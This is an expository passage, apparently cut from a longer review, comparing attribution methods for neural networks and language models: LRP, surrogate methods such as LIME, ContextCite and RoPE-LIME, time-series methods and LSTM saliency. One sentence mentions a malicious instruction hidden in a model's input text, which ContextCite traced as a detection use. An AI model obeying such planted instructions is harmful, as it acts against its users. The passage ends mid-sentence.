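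Lee and Millan Arias tested the faithfulness of DynamicLRP on four of the 15 models. Two were language models that answer a question by picking out a passage from a text. The highest-scoring token was inside the model's chosen answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, and inside the correct answer 93.7% and 95.1% of the time, respectively. The test is fairly easy because a method can score well by pointing to the answer, even if the model relied on other words to find it.

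For the two image classifiers, the researchers blurred out the most relevant parts first and then, separately, the least relevant parts first. A good attribution should make the output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves:

| Method | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| Existing LRP software | 1.69 | 1.46 |
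| SmoothGrad | 1.50 | not tested |
| Gradient | 0.73 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | not tested | 0.10 |
| GradientSHAP | not tested | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | not tested | 0.00 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The tie on the vision transformer is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias set up DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. In this setup, DynamicLRP skips the softmax. The tie is good evidence that the software works, but not that its rules are better. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP's lead came from identifying pixels that did not matter, while the existing software was slightly better at finding the ones that did. The tests did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, so they provide no comparison between LRP and surrogates.

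The paper's title calls DynamicLRP "model-agnostic", a term that Ribeiro and colleagues used for methods that only need to query the model. DynamicLRP needs the computation graph, and therefore the weights, the stored activations and a model written in software that can calculate gradients. It cannot explain a random forest or a commercial model available only through an interface, so "architecture-agnostic" would be a better description.

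### Mixture-of-experts models

Some networks have gradients and still cause trouble for backward methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual design. A router scores every expert, selects the K highest, and converts their scores into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is

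y = Σ over selected experts e of gₑ(x) × Eₑ(x)

where Eₑ(x) is the expert's output and gₑ(x) is its weight. This design is common in recent open models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies six, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

A small change to the input can make the router select a different expert, and the output can then jump. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with one input z and two experts. The router selects the expert that computes z + 1 when z is positive and the one that computes 2z − 1 when z is negative, so the output jumps from −1 to 1 as z passes 0. The gradient is undefined at z = 0 and equals 1 just to the right of 0, so even there it does not reflect the nearby jump.

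Integrated Gradients also misses the jump. From a baseline of z = −1 to an input of z = 1, the output rises from −3 to 2, a change of 5. The gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, so its average is 1.5 and the score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The missing 2 is the size of the jump. Using more points on the line does not recover it, so a completeness gap that does not shrink as points are added may indicate this problem. The softmax weights do not prevent jumps either. When one expert replaces another at a tie, both have the same non-zero weight, so the output changes suddenly unless the two experts give the same output.

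Gibaru and Nyiri replace the gradient at such a point with a set of values between those of the competing experts. This is mathematically sound, but a user who wants one score per feature still has to choose from the set. Their experiments used VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, neither of which has a router.

Away from these boundaries, backward methods can pass through the selected experts, which are ordinary networks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed on two models that each mixture-of-experts layer's output adds to the running total as usual, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the study could not compare two inputs inside the layer, because the router may send them to different experts. DeepLIFT is likely to have the same difficulty if the input and its baseline go to different experts, because each expert then has activations for only one of the two.

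It is also unclear how much credit the router should get. An expert's contribution is the product of its router weight and its output, gₑ(x) × Eₑ(x). The weight alone is a poor measure of this contribution because a selected expert may output almost nothing, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) points out. An LRP user could assign all of the product's relevance to the expert, or pass half of it to the router, as AttnLRP does with attention. Assigning it all to the expert leaves out why the router chose that expert, much as freezing attention patterns leaves gaps in Anthropic's attribution graphs. DynamicLRP does not settle which option is better, because its 47 operations do not include selecting the K largest values and none of its 15 test models was a mixture of experts.

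Query-based methods do account for the jump. In the example with one input, KernelSHAP gives z the full 5. But in a large language model, masking one word can change which experts process many of the other tokens, in many layers. A surrogate fitted to those outputs averages over many combinations of experts, and a weighted sum may be a poor match for all of them. LIME's error estimate would at least reveal a poor match.

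## Language models reachable only through an interface

Many companies keep their language models' weights private and let people use the models only over the internet. This rules out backward-propagation methods, because the interface returns neither gradients nor activations. Surrogate methods should still work, but they need a number for each altered input, and a language model returns text.

The usual way to score a prompt with a sentence removed is to compute the log-probability of the model's original response. A language model generates one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If this sum falls sharply when a sentence is removed from the prompt, that sentence mattered to the response.

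"Model-agnostic" methods for language models often depend on next-token probabilities. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) use the term for a score that ignores the model's architecture. The score still needs next-token probabilities, which they describe as easy to get when the model runs locally, as opposed to through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

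### What the providers return

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a Meta study by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users any log-probabilities. It could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which do.

Developers' forum posts suggest that GPT-5's support for log-probabilities is more complicated. In January 2026, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but an empty list if the answer had to follow a fixed format. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview has offered them. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the expected error for the GPT-5 series and a GPT-5.3 chat model. Support also varies among Google's models. A user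 in *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error from Gemini 2.0 Flash and, apparently, from every other model they tried.

Forum posts are weak evidence, and all of these reports predate the companies' newest models. Anyone planning to fit a surrogate should first test the exact model and settings they will use.

Even a provider that returns log-probabilities may not return the ones that attribution needs. They usually describe the response the model has just written, which may differ from the original once the prompt changes. Scoring the original response requires the log-probability of each of its tokens under the changed prompt, which an interface that reports only on new text does not provide. This matters less for single-word answers, because the interface may list several candidates for the first token. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* found that GPT-4.1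 nano accepted a request for the top 20. But when a model is almost certain of one answer, the list can omit the alternative.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a particular statement. It follows LIME's procedure, usually with sentences as the features, but drops the closeness weights and makes every combination of sentences equally likely. For each mask, it computes the probability p that the model would give its original response, converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), and fits the scores with lasso alone.

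Probabilities are converted to log-odds because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't take. On the log-odds scale, a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 counts about as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.08, since each divides the odds by about 11.

Lasso lets the method fit a surrogate with few queries. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 masks. Lasso can still work because two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and it sets most of the other coefficients to zero. Removing both sentences had roughly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

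Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarising news articles. They measured how much the response's log-probability dropped after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions.

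With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat every other method tested: removing one sentence at a time, averaging attention weights, measuring gradient size, and comparing similarity of meaning. It could not have beaten one-at-a-time removal on the single most important sentence, because that method directly measures the drop caused by removing each sentence. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

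These results are good evidence that a sparse surrogate can predict the effect of deleting sentences. They are weaker evidence against backward methods, because both measures test what ContextCite was fitted to do and the only backward method it was compared with was a plain gradient.

The scores are still useful in practice. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But both models have public weights, so anyone running them can compute the probability of any response. On most closed models, the obstacle is computing the probability of the original response.

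### When only text comes back

If the interface returns only text, the surrogate has to predict how much each new response resembles the original response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores that can measure this resemblance for one target sentence of the original.

The first is cosine similarity. A separate network turns each sentence of the new response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the similarity between the target sentence and the closest sentence in the new response.

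The second score uses a network trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. With z as the network's raw score for each verdict,

score = exp(z_entail) / [ exp(z_entail) + exp(z_contradict) ]

This can recognise a paraphrase that uses different words. But it ignores the "neither" verdict, which is the right one when the new response doesn't mention the fact. The score then depends on which of the two wrong verdicts the network rates higher.

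Generated text is also noisy. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) make this objection to gSMILE, a version of LIME that regenerates text for each altered prompt and measures the distance between texts. A small change to the prompt can produce a very different response. If the provider samples tokens at random, the response can change even if the prompt stays the same.

A surrogate can work even when fitted only to generated text. Rezaee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of facts and asked it to write biographies, then used a text-only version of LIME to select the facts behind a given sentence. They asked the model to write again, once from the selected facts alone and once from all the others, and subtracted the second entailment score from the first. This gap was 0.131 for text-only LIME and 0.149 for LIME with log-probabilities. On Gemma 2 9B, text-only LIME had a gap of 0.250,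 compared with 0.160 for GradientSHAP, which had full access to the model. This test probably favours text-only LIME, because that method was also fitted to regenerated text.

### A surrogate trained on the model's past answers

Text-only LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt. Rezaee and colleagues propose to collect prompts and responses from about 20,000 queries in advance and train one surrogate on them. Their surrogate is an energy-based model, which gives each pair of prompt and response a number, E, that should be low if the two belong together. It has about 181 million parameters, far fewer than the models it explains have.

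Training contrasts each true pair with false ones. The loss for a pair is

−log [ h(true pair) / ( h(true pair) + Σ h(false pairs) ) ], with h = exp(−E/τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other language models, so the surrogate learns the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, so it has to learn which sentences go together. Both kinds are necessary. In a test on GPT-4o-mini's answers, the surrogate had to choose between the true source of a sentence and a distractor on the same topic. It was right 57.2% of the time after training on style alone, 84.2% with mismatched parts alone and 95.4% with both.

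A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Training lowers the energy of the selected sentences paired with the target sentence, raises the energy of the unselected ones, and penalises selecting too many. Once trained, this network can explain a response without further queries to the language model.

The results on the biographies, measured by the same entailment gap, were respectable:

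| How the facts were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that their surrogate does better than the models' own explanations, which is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own explanations had the largest gap of all. With cosine similarity in place of entailment, the surrogate's gap fell to 0.023 on both models, about a tenth of the gap for simple word matching. Word matching does well here because a biography written from a list of facts repeats many of their words.

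Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness only on Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. For GPT-4o-mini, the one closed model they explained, they checked only whether the surrogate agreed with other language models about which sentences mattered. The surrogate's top sentence was among those that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest or second highest in 75% of cases. But two explainers can agree on a plausible sentence that GPT-4o-mini did not use. The surrogate learns mostly from naturally occurring pairs, so it may learn which sentences usually appear together instead of what changes when one is missing. The researchers acknowledge that their method is observational and offer an optional training step that queries the model with shortened prompts.

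### Explaining a closed model with an open one

RoPE-LIME handles missing log-probabilities by taking them from a different model. Picov and Goru query GPT-4o-mini once, then give masked versions of the prompt to Qwen-8B, an open model. They measure how much each mask changes the probabilities that Qwen assigns to the words in GPT-4o-mini's response. A LIME-style fit turns these changes into scores, with each masked prompt's closeness to the original measured in Qwen's representation of words and their positions.

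The score of feature i is |βᵢ| / Σ |βⱼ|, where β is the list of fitted coefficients. The scores are therefore shares of a total and do not show whether a word made the response more or less likely.

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 general-knowledge questions, after marking the five most influential words in each question by hand. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question.

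| Measure | gSMILE on GPT-4o-mini | RoPE-LIME on Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| Area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) | 0.431 | 0.563 |

RoPE-LIME did better, but only a little better than chance on the second measure. On questions about longer texts, where the correct attributions were the sentences annotators had marked as supporting facts, its F1 was 0.927 for texts of two or three sentences and 0.455 for texts of nine to eleven. Removing one sentence at a time scored 0.848 and 0.272. These comparisons somewhat favor RoPE-LIME because Picov and Goru report the best of several sampling settings for each length.

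The bigger problem is that human labels show which words should matter rather than which words GPT-4o-mini relied on, so Qwen could score perfectly while giving a wrong account of the closed model. RoPE-LIME assumes that if two models assign high probability to the same response, they rely on the same words to do so.

### How well one model's attributions predict another's

Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption on eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". For each model, they recorded the log-odds,

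ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

then deleted one sentence at a time, including those in the instructions and the question, and recorded the change. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.06. The log-odds are 2.71. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the log-odds fall to 0.69, so the sentence's attribution is 2.02. This is occlusion, with no surrogate fitted.

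The log-odds are a clever choice because they connect the interface to the inside of the model. The log-probability of token t is z · uₜ − C, where z is the model's final internal state, uₜ is a fixed vector for that token, and C is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels C:

ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false)

Two numbers from the interface therefore give the position of the hidden state along one direction, even though the state itself remains private.

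For each of the 55 pairs of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. For pairs of an open model and a closed or remotely hosted one, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions was 0.168.

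Random noise does not explain the low agreement, because repeated runs of the same models were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. The true agreement about the text may be slightly lower than 0.451, because deleting the question moves most models away from their answer, whatever the passage says. This kind of shared reaction was enough to produce an r² of 0.175. When deletions were limited to the passage, the median r² was 0.404, and shared reactions accounted for almost none of it.

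It is tempting to conclude that models agree on answers but not on reasons. Chlenski and colleagues show that this is too simple, by splitting the questions according to the correct answer:

| Questions | Predictions (r²) | Attributions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models correct, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
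| Both models correct, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two competent models both have high log-odds on the true questions and low log-odds on the false ones. That alone produces a high r², even if their confidence on individual questions is barely related. The r² of 0.718 therefore mostly measures agreement on the answer, so the gap between it and 0.451 is less informative than it seems. But an r² of about 0.4 or 0.5 still leaves at least half of the variation in attributions unexplained.

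Other datasets gave similar results. Agreement was higher on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven settings.

### Attention patterns

An open model also lets researchers inspect its internal workings, such as how much attention it gives each sentence. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across the five models that the team ran itself, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the effect of deleting a sentence in another, with a median r² of 0.002. Attention is never negative, so it cannot show whether a sentence counts for or against an answer. It predicted the size of the effect better, with an r² of 0.12 to 0.14 for sentences in the passage.

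A different internal measure did much better. How far an open model's final state moved when a passage sentence was deleted had an r² of 0.425 with the size of the effect in another model. This measure requires both changing the input and reading the model's internals, whereas attention only describes an ordinary forward pass. Chlenski and colleagues did not test gradients, Integrated Gradients or LRP, so we don't know whether a backward method on an open model would predict a closed model's behaviour better than deletion does.

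### What this means for an audit

An auditor who uses an open model to explain a closed one is guessing about the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, its prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Chance was 29% on the first group, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a useful guide to whether its prediction was right.

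An auditor can reasonably choose the open model whose predictions agree most with the closed model's, since pairs of models that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The auditor can then delete the sentences the open model picked out and query the closed model again to test whether it relied on them too. This requires only text input and output. It won't find sentences that only the closed model relied on, though finding those may be the purpose of the audit.

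The provider can also change the model. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but these results had a correlation of only 0.925 with attributions collected about two months earlier. An auditor therefore needs to record the date of the runs as well as the model's name.

The study's figures apply to multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is one of a few known labels. RoPE-LIME and the energy-based surrogate are meant to explain free text, which is what most people use language models to write and which has no equivalent of the log-odds between "true" and "false". The study could also include only models that return log-probabilities. For those models, an auditor with a multiple-choice task can delete sentences and measure the effect directly, without an open model. The study has no measurements for Claude and the GPT-5 family, where a substitute would be most useful.

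## Order, length and memory in sequences

The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words, but LIME and the gradient both return one score per word, so neither directly shows the effect of order. Surrogate methods such as LIME also never query the model with the words in a different order. Backward methods such as the gradient follow the calculation the network made, which depends on word order, but in a recurrent network the signal can fade before it reaches the first words.

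### What a mask leaves out

Take the sentence "Bob is not a bad boy", and suppose that a sentiment model gives these probabilities of "positive" when a mask removes "not", "bad" or both:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.9 |

With these two words as the features, KernelSHAP gives "not" a score of +0.35 and "bad" a score of +0.05. "Bad" therefore counts towards a positive prediction, although on its own it lowers the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.1.

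Adding a term for the pair "not" and "bad" solves part of the problem. With −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.9 for the pair, the surrogate fits all four rows exactly. But it would also add 0.9 for "Bob is bad, not good", which contains the same two words in the opposite order. Masking can't reveal this mistake because it never reorders words.

### ReX

*ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) adds order to existing surrogate methods by changing only the features and the samples. The new features are statements about position that are true or false of each sample. Some concern one word, such as "the word 'only' appears, but not in first place", an example from a model that judged "He could solve only the problem" to be negative. Others concern two words, such as "'bad' comes at least one place after 'not'". The surrogate is still a weighted sum, and each statement gets a coefficient just as each word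 does.

Most of these statements would be useless with ordinary samples, because the order never changes. ReX therefore deletes some words from each altered sentence and swaps two of the others. For text, it limits the number of statements by considering only positions within five places of each other.

For "Bob is not a bad boy", ordinary LIME gave high positive scores to both "not" and "bad". ReX gave its highest score to "not" coming before "bad", and a negative score to each word alone. The ReX explanation fits the model better, because the model classified "Bob is a bad boy" as negative.

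Liu and Zhang measured how often each surrogate predicted the model's verdict on altered inputs. Five of the models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the sixth looked for anomalies in heart recordings. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Model | LIME | LIME with ReX | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP with ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.5 | 75.1 | 63.6 | 86.1 |
| BERT | 55.8 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 83.8 |
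| T5 | 66.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-2 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 56.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 | 54.4 | 62.7 | 51.1 | 61.8 |
| Anomaly detector | 62.3 | 80.1 | 62.9 | 77.4 |

These are large gains, but the test may favour ReX. In this experiment, the ordinary versions of LIME and KernelSHAP replaced words with alternatives suggested by BERT, so every sample had the original length. Their feature for position i is 1 if that position still holds its original word. Deleting "Bob" from the start of the sentence moves every other word one place to the left, so no position holds its original word, and the ordinary surrogate treats the sentence as if all six words were gone.

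If the test inputs included deletions like this, ordinary LIME could not have done well on many of them. Liu and Zhang say only that the inputs come from "the perturbation model", which could mean the original one or ReX's extended one. Ordinary LIME did little better than chance on several models, which suggests the extended one. The comparison would then still be fair for someone who wants to know how the model treats shorter and rearranged sentences, but less fair as a test of whether LIME explains the original sentence.

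It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from order. Liu and Zhang removed the one-word statements and then the two-word statements, and found that both kinds helped, but they did not test unordered pairs, which would have fixed the "not bad" problem without any information about position.

The experiment on BERT also included DecompX, a method designed for that kind of model. It scored 60.8%, which was better than ordinary LIME and KernelSHAP but worse than either with ReX. DecompX splits the network's internal values into a part for each word and carries these parts forward through the layers, so it is not a standard backward method. Unlike the surrogates' scores, its scores were not fitted to predict the model's outputs on altered sentences. The experiment did not include gradients, Integrated Gradients or LRP, so it does not show whether surrogates with ReX beat backward methods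 on sequences.

There is better evidence that including word position in explanations helps people. Liu and Zhang applied ReX to Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. An LSTM classified "He never fails in any exam" as positive and a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails as negative. Anchors explained both predictions with the same rule, the presence of "never" and "fails". With ReX, the rule for the first sentence required "fails" to come directly after "never", and the rule for the second required it to come later.

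They then asked 19 computer science undergraduates to predict the LSTM's output on new sentences. When the students guessed, they were right 48.3% of the time with ordinary rules and 87.3% with ReX's rules. They also guessed more often with ReX's rules. The new sentences came from the researchers' own perturbation model, so the same doubt applies here, but a difference this large is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of sentences.

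### Dividing up a single series

Unlike text, which comes in words, a series of readings has no obvious parts. *TS-MULE* (2021), which describes another version of LIME for time series, points out that superpixels in an image usually correspond to something a person can recognise, but that nothing similar works for time series in general. Masking single readings works poorly because removing one reading from a heartbeat may not change the model's output.

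Time series also make it harder to say which samples are close to the original. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) raises the question of whether "local" should mean readings at neighbouring times or readings with a similar past. It also warns that adding random noise to each reading breaks the relationship between one reading and the next, so the model is run on a series that could not have occurred.

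Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, offer an answer to each of these problems. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg set out the procedure:

1. **Find the segments.** LIMESegment slides a window of fixed length along the series and calculates the correlation between every pair of windows. It links each window to the one it resembles most, and joins neighbouring windows when the closest match is the next one along. It then compares each window's ratio of mean to standard deviation with that of the windows on either side, merges the most similar, and stops at the number of segments that the user asked for.
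2. **Replace the dropped segments.** It breaks the series into frequencies, finds one that persists throughout, and turns this back into an ordinary series. This background signal fills the gaps.
3. **Weight the samples.** It measures how close each altered series is to the original with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress parts of one series to line it up with the other.
4. **Fit the surrogate.** The coefficients of a ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients, are the segments' scores.

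The second step of merging is necessary because correlation ignores level and scale. For example, the readings 60, 61, 62 and 80, 84, 88 have a correlation of 1.

Dynamic time warping matters when a pattern shifts in time. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart. Comparing them position by position gives a distance of √2. Dynamic time warping can match the first series' two opening zeros with the second's single opening zero, so the spikes line up and the distance is 0. Ignoring the shift is sensible when comparing heartbeats that start at slightly different moments, but not when the model depends on exactly when the spike occurs.

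The background signal should look more natural than a flat line, but it preserves the series' most persistent rhythm. If the model relies on that rhythm, replacing a segment with the background signal may hardly change the output, so the segment gets a low attribution score, much as black pixels do with a black baseline.

Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks. Users still have to choose the window length and the number of segments, and according to the Würzburg slides, the results depend heavily on how one divides and samples the series.

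In *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, an undergraduate project without peer review, Richards (2023) had trouble with these choices. He adapted the method to long recordings from wearable devices and added noise with a standard deviation one millionth that of the data. No explanation stayed the same in any trial. The original method was for short, single series, so this result is little evidence of how it performs on them. The score also requires both explanations to match, which LIME's random sampling could prevent even without added noise.

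### Why gradients favour late steps

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates its memory cell c and its output h as follows:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here c̃ₜ is the new content from the current step. The input gate iₜ sets how much of it to write, the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result to pass on. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the previous output.

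A gradient has to travel back through every update. Along the memory cell, each step multiplies it by that step's forget gate. If every forget gate is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.04 of its original size after 30 steps and 0.0006 after 70. The gradient can also travel through the gates and the new content, but there it is repeatedly multiplied by the network's weights and usually fades too. In the resulting map, the last few steps look important and the first ones look irrelevant. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

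How much the gradient shrinks over a sequence depends on what the network has learned. With a forget gate of 0.99, about half of the gradient is left after 70 steps.

Ismail and colleagues tested the effect on artificial sequences of 100 steps. Each was random noise except for a block of steps in which they raised or lowered some of the values, and the network had to say which. They compared a standard LSTM with one that uses input-cell attention, their own modification, which lets the network consult all the earlier inputs at every step. The overlap score measures how well the gradients match the input:

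| Position of the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Modified LSTM: accuracy | Modified LSTM: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row looks like the most striking failure, but it is no evidence against gradients. The standard LSTM was hardly better than guessing, so it had learned nothing about the early block for a map to show. The middle row is much better evidence. The network was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the block, yet the overlap was zero to three decimal places. (All the scores are low partly because the measure compares the gradients with the size of every input value, including the noise. A map that marked the block perfectly would not score 1.)

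An experiment with brain scans supports this. Removing the 10% of values with the largest gradients in a standard LSTM reduced its accuracy by 2%. Removing values selected using the modified network's gradients instead reduced the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so it had relied on information that its own gradients did not identify. More than 70% of the values selected using the standard LSTM's gradients came from rest periods, and a network trained on those periods alone did no better than chance.

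The remedy changes the network, so it can't help explain an LSTM already in use. The problem seems to come from recurrence more than from gradients in general. An LSTM with ordinary self-attention, which gives the output a direct connection to every step, had overlap scores of 0.048, 0.048 and 0.045 for the three positions. Transformers also have such direct connections. Query-based methods avoid the problem in any architecture because they use no gradients.

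Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient and took it to represent the more elaborate backward methods. That is questionable, because LRP treats an LSTM's gates differently than the plain gradient does.

### How LRP handles gates

The LSTM's update contains products of a gate and a signal, such as fₜcₜ₋₁, and LRP's basic rule covers only weighted sums. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues give all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Their reasoning is that the signal carries the information, while the gate only controls how much of it gets through. The sum of the two products then divides its relevance in proportion to their size:

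R(cₜ₋₁) = [ fₜcₜ₋₁ / cₜ ] × R(cₜ)

The new content c̃ₜ gets the rest.

Suppose that an LSTM reads three words with a forget gate of 0.5. The first word writes 4 to the memory cell, the second writes nothing and the third writes 1. The memory is 4 after the first word, 2 after the second and 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 after the third. If this final value is the output, the scores are:

| Word | Amount written | Gradient with respect to that amount | LRP |
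|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient ranks the second word above the first, although the second contributed nothing. LRP correctly divides the output of 2 equally between the first and third words. But multiplying the gradient by the amount written to memory gives the same scores, so LRP's advantage here comes from accounting for what each word contributed, not from preserving memory that has faded in the network.

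In a full LSTM, gradient times input also includes the effect of small changes in the gates, while LRP holds the gates constant. LRP is simpler as a result, but it omits the effect that words have through the gates. If "not" matters only because it changes how much of "bad" enters the memory, LRP assigns the relevance to "bad".

### Two comparisons on recurrent text models

Before transformers became dominant, two studies compared attribution methods on recurrent networks for text. Correct attribution scores were not available for ordinary sentences, so both studies used tasks designed to make part of the answer known.

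*Evaluating Neural Network Explanation Methods Using Hybrid Documents and Morphosyntactic Agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) tests attribution methods on two tasks. In the first, a classifier labels a text made of sentences from documents with different labels. If it chooses one of those labels, the highest-scoring word should come from a document with that label. In the second, the network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The highest score should go to the verb's subject, even if other nouns come between them.

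The most effective methods overall were LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE, the researchers' own version of LIME. LIMSSE queries the model on random substrings of the text, so its samples vary in length and usually keep neighbouring words together. The study gives little reason to prefer either family, since two of the top methods are backward methods and one is a surrogate. It suggests that a surrogate for text benefits from samples that resemble natural text.

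In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) first tested attribution methods on an LSTM that added or subtracted two numbers hidden in a sequence, a task where the correct contributions are obvious. They then took a network that sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment, deleted words in order of their attribution scores, and tracked the network's accuracy. LRP did best overall against gradient methods, occlusion and contextual decomposition, a method specific to LSTMs. Two of the researchers, Müller and Samek, had helped to invent LRP. The study did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, so it supports LRP over simpler backward methods and occlusion, but not over surrogates.

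### Influence that passes through generated text

Language models that generate text have a different kind of memory, because each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written. Suppose a prompt describes Ann buying three $6 tickets with a $20 note. The model first writes "The tickets cost $18" and then "Her change is $2".

A common approach to explaining the second sentence scores each sentence of the prompt by its direct effect and ignores the model's own earlier sentence. But once "$18" has been written, the model can produce "$2" without the price or the number of tickets, so removing either from the prompt may hardly affect the probability of "$2". The $20 note gets nearly all the credit, although the answer depends on all three facts.

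Methods from either family can miss the indirect influence. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a surrogate all miss it if they hold the earlier text fixed and discard its score.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the missing influence to existing attribution methods. Their framework, CAGE, first uses any such method to score everything that came before each generated sentence, including the model's own text. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1. In the ticket example, the results might be:

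| Sentence explained | Price | Number of tickets | $20 note | "The tickets cost $18" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tickets cost $18" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "Her change is $2" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

CAGE then passes the 0.6 back to the facts behind "$18". The price and the number of tickets each get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the note keeps its 0.4, and the total is 1. For longer answers, the influence may pass through several sentences. If A is the matrix of direct scores, the total influence is

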